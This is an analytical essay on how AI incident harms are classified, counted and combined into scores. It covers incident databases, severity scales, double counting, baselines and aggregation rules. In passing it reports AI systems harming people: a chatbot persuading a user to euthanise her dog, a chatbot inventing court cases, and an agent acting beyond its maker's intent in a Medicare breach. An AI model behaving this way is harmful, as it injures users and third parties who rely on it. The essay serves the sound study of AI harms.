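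For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and every contributing failure that applied. If an incident had more than two harms, they kept the two most severe. If the facts were unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have her dog put down, they classified the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

| Category of harm | Times recorded | Most common harm in the category |
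|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Swamping places meant for human work (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualization (46) |
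| Financial and business | 62 | Lost money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution and energy use (1 each) |

The counts add up to 802. If each of the 499 incidents had at least one harm, 303 of them, or about three in five, must have had two. This figure is rough, because assuming the worst probably raised it, and the limit of two harms meant that any incident with three or more was counted as having two.

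Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. Autonomy harms fell on someone other than the user or developer in all but one case, and political and economic harms fell on society at large in all but one. Only reputational harms tended to fall on those who used or made the system. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the direct user was usually the victim. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, but the earlier analysis used language models to classify its incidents, so part of the difference may come from the method.

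The study reports which harms went with which failures and victims, but not which harms occurred together. Its coded data are public, so another researcher could count the pairs of harms. Some of the incidents suggest which pairs they would find. When fraudsters faked an executive's voice to rob his company, the executive was impersonated and the company lost money. When an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online, many people believed it was real, and then the American stock market dipped.

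In other incidents, several failures combined to cause one harm. For example, lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. The harm would have been avoided if either the chatbot had not invented the cases or the lawyers had checked them, so a scorer who recorded one harm for each failure would overstate the damage.

The most common contributing failure was malicious use, with 198 incidents, mostly involving faked images, voices or videos of real people. Li and colleagues call this a failure even if the program did not malfunction.

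### Tracing a harm to its source

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Georgetown centre that published Hoffmann's earlier work with Frase, classifies incidents by how the harm came about. It follows the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the harmful outcome, and identifies six mechanisms. The examples below apply these mechanisms to the health assistant.

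| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The company builds the assistant to sell patients treatments they don't need |
| Misuse | Yes | A fraudster uses it to write fake doctors' letters |
| Attack on the system | Yes | A hacker makes it recommend the wrong doses |
| AI failure | No | It misses a heart attack |
| Failure of human oversight | No | A nurse who should check its answers approves a dangerous one |
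| Integration harm | No | It works as planned, but patients lose the night staff it replaced |

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from a non-random sample of more than 200 incidents, then checked them against 200 chosen at random from the AI Incident Database. Several mechanisms can operate at once. For example, the Medicare breach was probably both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, because the agent did something OpenAI had not intended and the company took weeks to notice.

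The number of mechanisms can differ from the number of harms. A patient who takes the wrong dose suffers the same injury whether a hacker or an ordinary error caused it, and one injury can involve both an AI error and a careless nurse. Classifying mechanisms is more useful for preventing harms than for counting them. For example, better security may stop the hacker but will not help patients who miss the night staff.

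Counting entries in an incident database doesn't give the number of harms. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents when Hoffmann wrote, but each may cover several instances of harm, and some entries follow news stories that combine related incidents into one.

The database also depends on what journalists choose to report. Hoffmann expects it to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few integration harms. According to both studies, incident databases miss harms that build up slowly, such as people becoming less able to think for themselves as they rely on AI. Li and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own testing. The Medicare breach began as such a problem, and Services Australia had not detected it, so journalists might never have reported it if OpenAI had not sent its email.

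## Adding several harms into one score

Listing each incident's harms separately doesn't show which incident was worse. A regulator who can investigate only a few incidents needs a ranking, and the obvious method is to give each harm a number and add up the numbers for each incident. The total is meaningful only if the numbers share a scale and no loss is counted twice.

### Thirteen ratings for one incident

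The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident's harm in 13 categories, such as physical harm and financial loss, and doesn't add up the ratings. A language model reads reports from the AI Incident Database and rates each category on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Ten of the categories come from the Georgetown centre's work on AI harm, according to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (harm to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

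One incident can appear in several categories. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to rob a man, who is then afraid to answer his phone, the incident counts as both financial and psychological harm. Adding up the category counts would therefore count some incidents more than once. The Negligible level also includes incidents with no reported harm in that category, and the scale leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

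The levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose someone numbers them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and adds the numbers across all thirteen categories anyway. An incident that harmed nobody scores 13. An incident that is catastrophic in one category and negligible in the other twelve scores 5 + 12 = 17. An incident at the second-lowest level in five categories and negligible in the other eight scores 10 + 8 = 18, so it ranks as worse than the catastrophe.

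Simon Mylius, who built the original tool, avoided this mistake. He explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that the levels are meant to compare incidents within a category, and that he does not claim a given level is equally bad across categories.

Even within a category, the ratings are fairly rough. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on the ten original kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The reviewers then settled their differences, and several of the eight language models tested matched the agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

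That standard is easy to meet, and agreed ratings are probably easier to match than one reviewer's, because discussion removes some mistakes. The test also didn't cover the three newer categories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found something similar in another small test, on injuries involving automated vehicles. A language model's average agreement with human raters was 0.69, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.56, but there were too few raters to show that the model was as good as a person. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that it has not finished systematically validating the tracker.

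### Counting each loss once

Suppose the man who followed the chatbot's advice loses three months' pay. Being short of money lowers his well-being by 6 units, because he can't heat his flat or visit his sister, and worrying about it lowers his well-being by another 4. A scorer who enters 6 for lost wages, 4 for distress and 10 for "loss of well-being" gets 20. The right total is 10, because the entry for loss of well-being already includes the other two.

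Partial overlaps are harder to spot. If the scorer rates the lost wages by all their effects on the man, including his distress, that entry is already 10, and adding 4 for distress counts it twice, giving 14.

A workable rule is to score each person's final effects once and list the causes separately, without scores. Final effects, such as pain, worry and a cold flat, make someone's life worse in themselves. The bad advice and the lost pay are causes, which matter to the man because of what they lead to. A scorer can use either a figure for overall well-being or figures for its parts, but not both. The daughter's worry about her father gets its own entry because she is a different person.

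People disagree about whether some effects, such as the loss of privacy in the Medicare breach, are final. A counting rule can't settle this, so scorers should publish their list of final effects before they rate any incidents.

A total built from the same tracker data could easily count a loss more than once. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export with 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm. Each kind had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description, so each incident had 30 ratings. Anyone adding these ratings would have to check that the inferred harm was not the direct harm counted again.

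Whole incidents can also appear twice when researchers combine databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from three collections and uses a language model to match those that describe the same incident. Lawsuits, fines and recalls count as part of the original incident. Uncertain matches are kept separate, because merging records of two different incidents would erase one of them, whereas a missed match leaves a duplicate. This is sensible for a catalogue, but the duplicates would inflate a total of harm.

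### Subtracting the baseline before or after adding

A baseline-relative harm score counts losses and treats gains as zero. The total therefore depends on whether the scorer adds up the gains and losses before or after applying this rule. Suppose an assistant improves a user's health by 3 units and costs her 2 units of privacy. If the scorer combines the two first, she is better off by 1, so

Overall harm = max(0, 2 − 3) = 0

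If the scorer takes each respect separately,

Harm summed by respect = max(0, −3) + max(0, 2) = 2

The same thing happens across people. If Maya gains 3 units and Leo loses 2, the harm to the pair as a group is 0, but the sum of the harms to each person is 2. In a fuller example, each of them has both a gain and a loss.

| | Health | Privacy | Money | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
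| Leo | −4 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Both | −1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The harm is 6 if the scorer counts every loss in the first two rows (2 + 4), 3 if they count only people who are worse off overall, and 2 if they treat the pair as one group. Combining more results before looking for losses can lower the harm but never raise it, because more gains can cancel losses.

Users of the health-advice assistant have 50 fewer injuries per 10,000 than they would with no service, so the harm to the population as a whole is zero. Suppose older users have 3 more injuries and younger users have 53 fewer. The harm is then 3 injuries when scored by age group, and 5 when scored by individual if five injured users would have stayed well without the service.

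Letting a benefit offset a harm is often reasonable when both affect the same person, as when a rescuer has to break someone's leg to save her. It is harder to justify when they affect different people, because Maya's better health does nothing for Leo. But a health authority deciding whether to fund the assistant needs the net figure too, since it has to compare everyone's prospects with and without the service. The scorer should therefore report total harms and total benefits separately, because readers can calculate the net figure from the totals but can't recover the totals from the net figure.

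### Rules for combining harms

Even if all losses are on one scale of well-being and the scorer has removed any double counting, the choice of rule for combining them can determine which incident counts as worst.

| Incident | Well-being without and with the incident | Sum of losses | Worst single loss | Loss with extra weight for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one person | 100 → 40 | 60 | 60 | 3.7 |
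| B: ten people | 100 → 93 each | 70 | 7 | 3.6 |
| C: one person | 50 → 5 | 45 | 45 | 4.8 |

The last column takes the square root of each person's well-being before subtracting, so a loss counts more if it leaves someone badly off. B has the largest sum, A the worst single loss, and C the largest weighted loss.

If the score is the sum of the losses, every loss affects it, but enough small losses can outweigh any large one. Counting only the worst loss prevents this, but then an incident that ruins one life scores the same as one that ruins a thousand.

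The tracker offers a version of the worst-loss rule in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, where users can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. This avoids adding ordinal numbers, but it still treats level 4 for privacy as equal to level 4 for physical harm, an equivalence that Mylius declined to assert. The view is useful for finding incidents to read about, but it isn't a reliable ranking. The Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* view shows incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories. The number of these incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, though part of that rise may reflect more reporting, since reporting is voluntary.

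Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, also uses the worst rating as the overall score. Three language models rated answers to 200 patients' questions on six kinds of risky language, such as dosage instructions and overconfident claims. The ratings run from 0 to 5 based on what could happen if the patient acted on the answer, so a 4 is meant to be comparable across all six kinds. Doshi also reports how many kinds of risky language each answer contains, because an answer with one problem can have the same worst rating as an answer with five.

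A single total would hide differences between the six models that Doshi tested. Their average overall scores were all between 1.24 and 1.43, but two of the three medical models made more severe overconfident claims than the general models Doshi paired them with, and had lower scores for mentions of high-risk drugs. This finding is less reliable than it looks, because the three judges agreed least on these two categories (0.19 and 0.31, against 0.53 to 0.71 for the rest). Doshi declines to add severity levels because they are only ordered, but averages them over judges and answers, which also assumes that the steps between levels are the same size.

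Some researchers prefer a profile, which lists each kind of harm and gives no total. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) think agreement on numerical scores is nearly impossible when harms range from mental distress to a damaged reputation, so they rely on ranked levels of severity. A profile can use these levels without converting them to numbers, but it ranks two incidents only if one is at least as bad in every category and worse in at least one. If one incident injures a child and another exposes a million bank accounts, the regulator must decide which is worse because the profile doesn't rank them.

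Vei and colleagues compress each category's ratings into an index of how far they lean towards the severe end. The index spaces the levels evenly, so the unknown distances between levels remain partly a problem. Giudici and colleagues' later index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. Environmental harm scores highest on it, at 0.461. If every incident had the same rating on all three pathways, the figure would be about 0.462. Environmental harm therefore leads because almost every incident got the same rating for it, and the earlier index shows that this rating was very low. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, so their tentative suggestion to use the index for choosing priorities is odd.

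A good argument for giving extra weight to people who end up worst off is that 10 units matter more to someone who has little left. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. It requires the scorer to know how well off each person is, which an incident report rarely shows. The ranking also depends on the curve used for the weighting. Square roots put C first, but a gentler curve would bring the ranking closer to that of the plain sum.

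### Many people and small probabilities

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues start with the harm to one person and extend it to uncertain outcomes and then to whole populations. The simple method is to multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results for each person, and then add up everyone's totals. They note that Richens and colleagues sum over people this way, and they give several cases against doing so.

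One example concerns the speed of a driverless car. Driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Arriving on time has a utility of 1, arriving late 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the definition counts only the deaths that the slower speed would have prevented, so the expected harm per trip is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the slower speed. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower speed, but in the example most people prefer the faster one even after learning the figures.

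Beckers and colleagues therefore pass each probability through a weighting function w before multiplying:

Weighted expected harm = w(p₁)h₁ + w(p₂)h₂ + …

If w treats a chance of one in two million as zero, the faster car has a harm of 0 and the slower car still has 0.1, which matches what people choose. Such a weighting describes behaviour well but is a dangerous way to set policy. Over a billion trips, the faster car would kill 1,000 people and the slower one 500, and the weighted score would include none of these deaths. Beckers and colleagues recognise that describing choices is different from justifying them. They mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the 11 September 2001 attacks, presumably because they gave too much weight to the chance of another attack, and that deaths rose as a result.

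The weighted total also depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If w gives no weight to outcomes rarer than one in a million, a one-in-100,000 danger drops out of the total once the modeller splits it into 20 equally likely versions.

Beckers and colleagues also support adding up harms with an example that shows a problem with maximising expected utility. Billy is a healthy man whose organs could save five patients. Adding up utilities favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues instead take everyone's present state of health as the default, and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default already includes their coming deaths. If their default were staying alive, the paper's definition would imply that the hospital harms all five by refusing to take the organs, because they end up below the default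 and would have lived otherwise. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the choice of default, and the ban on killing Billy probably rests more on his rights than on any sum of harms.

Norcross raises a further problem for simple sums. If each headache does any harm at all, enough headaches add up to more than a death. With a death at 1,000,000 units and a moderate headache at 1, five million headaches equal five deaths. Yet most people think one early death is worse than five million moderate headaches. Norcross adds that people also judge five million one-in-a-million risks of death to be worse than one death when the risk comes from a poisonous gas, but less bad than five million headaches when it comes from driving to buy painkillers. Together, these judgements seem to form a circle in which the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks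 are worse than the death.

Beckers and colleagues reply that people overweight the frightening risk and underweight the familiar one, and so judge two different situations. That removes the contradiction, even though the expected number of deaths is five in both. The researchers also suggest that people may reasonably accept more risk from an activity they value, such as driving, than from a factory they never wanted.

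To handle unfair distributions, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty:

Harm to society = sum of individual harms + α, if a listed group is disproportionately harmed

A group is disproportionately harmed if its average harm exceeds the population's by more than a margin β. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, an average of 0.01 per person. If the victims are scattered at random, the total is 1,000. If they all live in one district of 5,000 people, the district's average is 0.2. With a β of 0.1, the district is disproportionately harmed, and the total rises to 1,000 + α. The modeller has to list the protected groups in advance.

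The penalty captures a real difference that the sum misses, but it is crude. A district just over the margin adds the same α as one far above it, so making an unfair policy more unfair adds no further penalty. If every available policy harms some listed group, the penalty cancels out and only the sums differ.

Another proposal puts a neutral range between harm and benefit. Beckers and colleagues imagine a child's birthday party where guests should bring a present worth $15 to $20. A cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. If a mild headache fell inside such a range, no number of mild headaches could add up to a harm as great as a death. But if losing a few minutes also fell inside the range, a company that wasted a few minutes of time for each of a hundred million people would have harmed nobody.

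### A death and a worse service

Suppose the health assistant's statistics record 30 injured users per 10,000, two of whom died. Users also rate its answers 78 out of 100, down from 83 for the previous version. The death figure is an absolute level, with no baseline subtracted, while the 5-point drop in the rating is measured against the previous version. Adding 2 deaths per 10,000 users to 5 rating points gives 7, which has no unit.

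The choice of units can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first assistant has 2 deaths per 10,000 users and a shortfall of 5 points, for a total of 7, and a rival has 1 death per 10,000 users and a shortfall of 7 points, for a total of 8. The rival looks worse. If the scorer counts deaths per 100,000 users instead, the totals are 20 + 5 = 25 for the first assistant and 10 + 7 = 17 for the rival, so the rival looks better.

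A common scale needs an exchange rate, such as how many lost points of service quality are as bad as one death. It also needs a common starting point. If the company compares its answers with a worse old version, the shortfall in quality shrinks while the number of deaths stays the same, so the total improves even though nobody is better off. The scorer would have to measure both harms from the same baseline, or both as absolute levels.

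An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database treats some very different harms as equally severe. It uses "Critical" both for incidents that killed or nearly killed many people and for serious disruption of financial, social or political interests on a national or global scale. Someone had to decide that these belong in the same category. The scale lets an analyst give them the same rating, but it provides no way to convert one kind of harm into the other so that they can be added.

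### A report in two parts

A report can avoid the exchange rate by giving levels and shortfalls in separate tables. For the health assistant, the levels per 10,000 users are:

| Final effect | With the assistant | Tolerable level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries, including deaths | 30 | 10 | 20 too many |
| Deaths (already in the row above) | 2 | None set | No verdict |

The comparisons keep added and averted injuries apart:

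| Baseline | Injuries added | Injuries averted | Net change | Rating of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 10 to 30 | 0 to 20 | 10 more | 5 points lower |
| Human phone line | 0 to 30 | 20 to 50 | 20 fewer | Not measured |
| No service | 5 | 55 | 50 fewer | Does not apply |

Some figures are ranges because the injury rates alone don't determine them. Within a row, the low figures occur together, as do the high ones. The figures for no service are exact only because the example assumes that five of the injured users would have stayed well without the service.

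The causes go in a separate list with no scores, so that a missed heart attack and the instruction to rest aren't counted as two injuries. The report should also give the injury figures for any group that might bear more than its share, such as older users, and state who chose the baselines and when.

An official with two tables can still decide what to do by writing a rule that uses both without adding them. For example, she could let the assistant stay open because it averts more injuries than it adds compared with the phone line, and require the company to cut its injury rate to 10 by a fixed date. She would have to defend that date, but she wouldn't have to claim to know how many points on a customer survey a death is worth.
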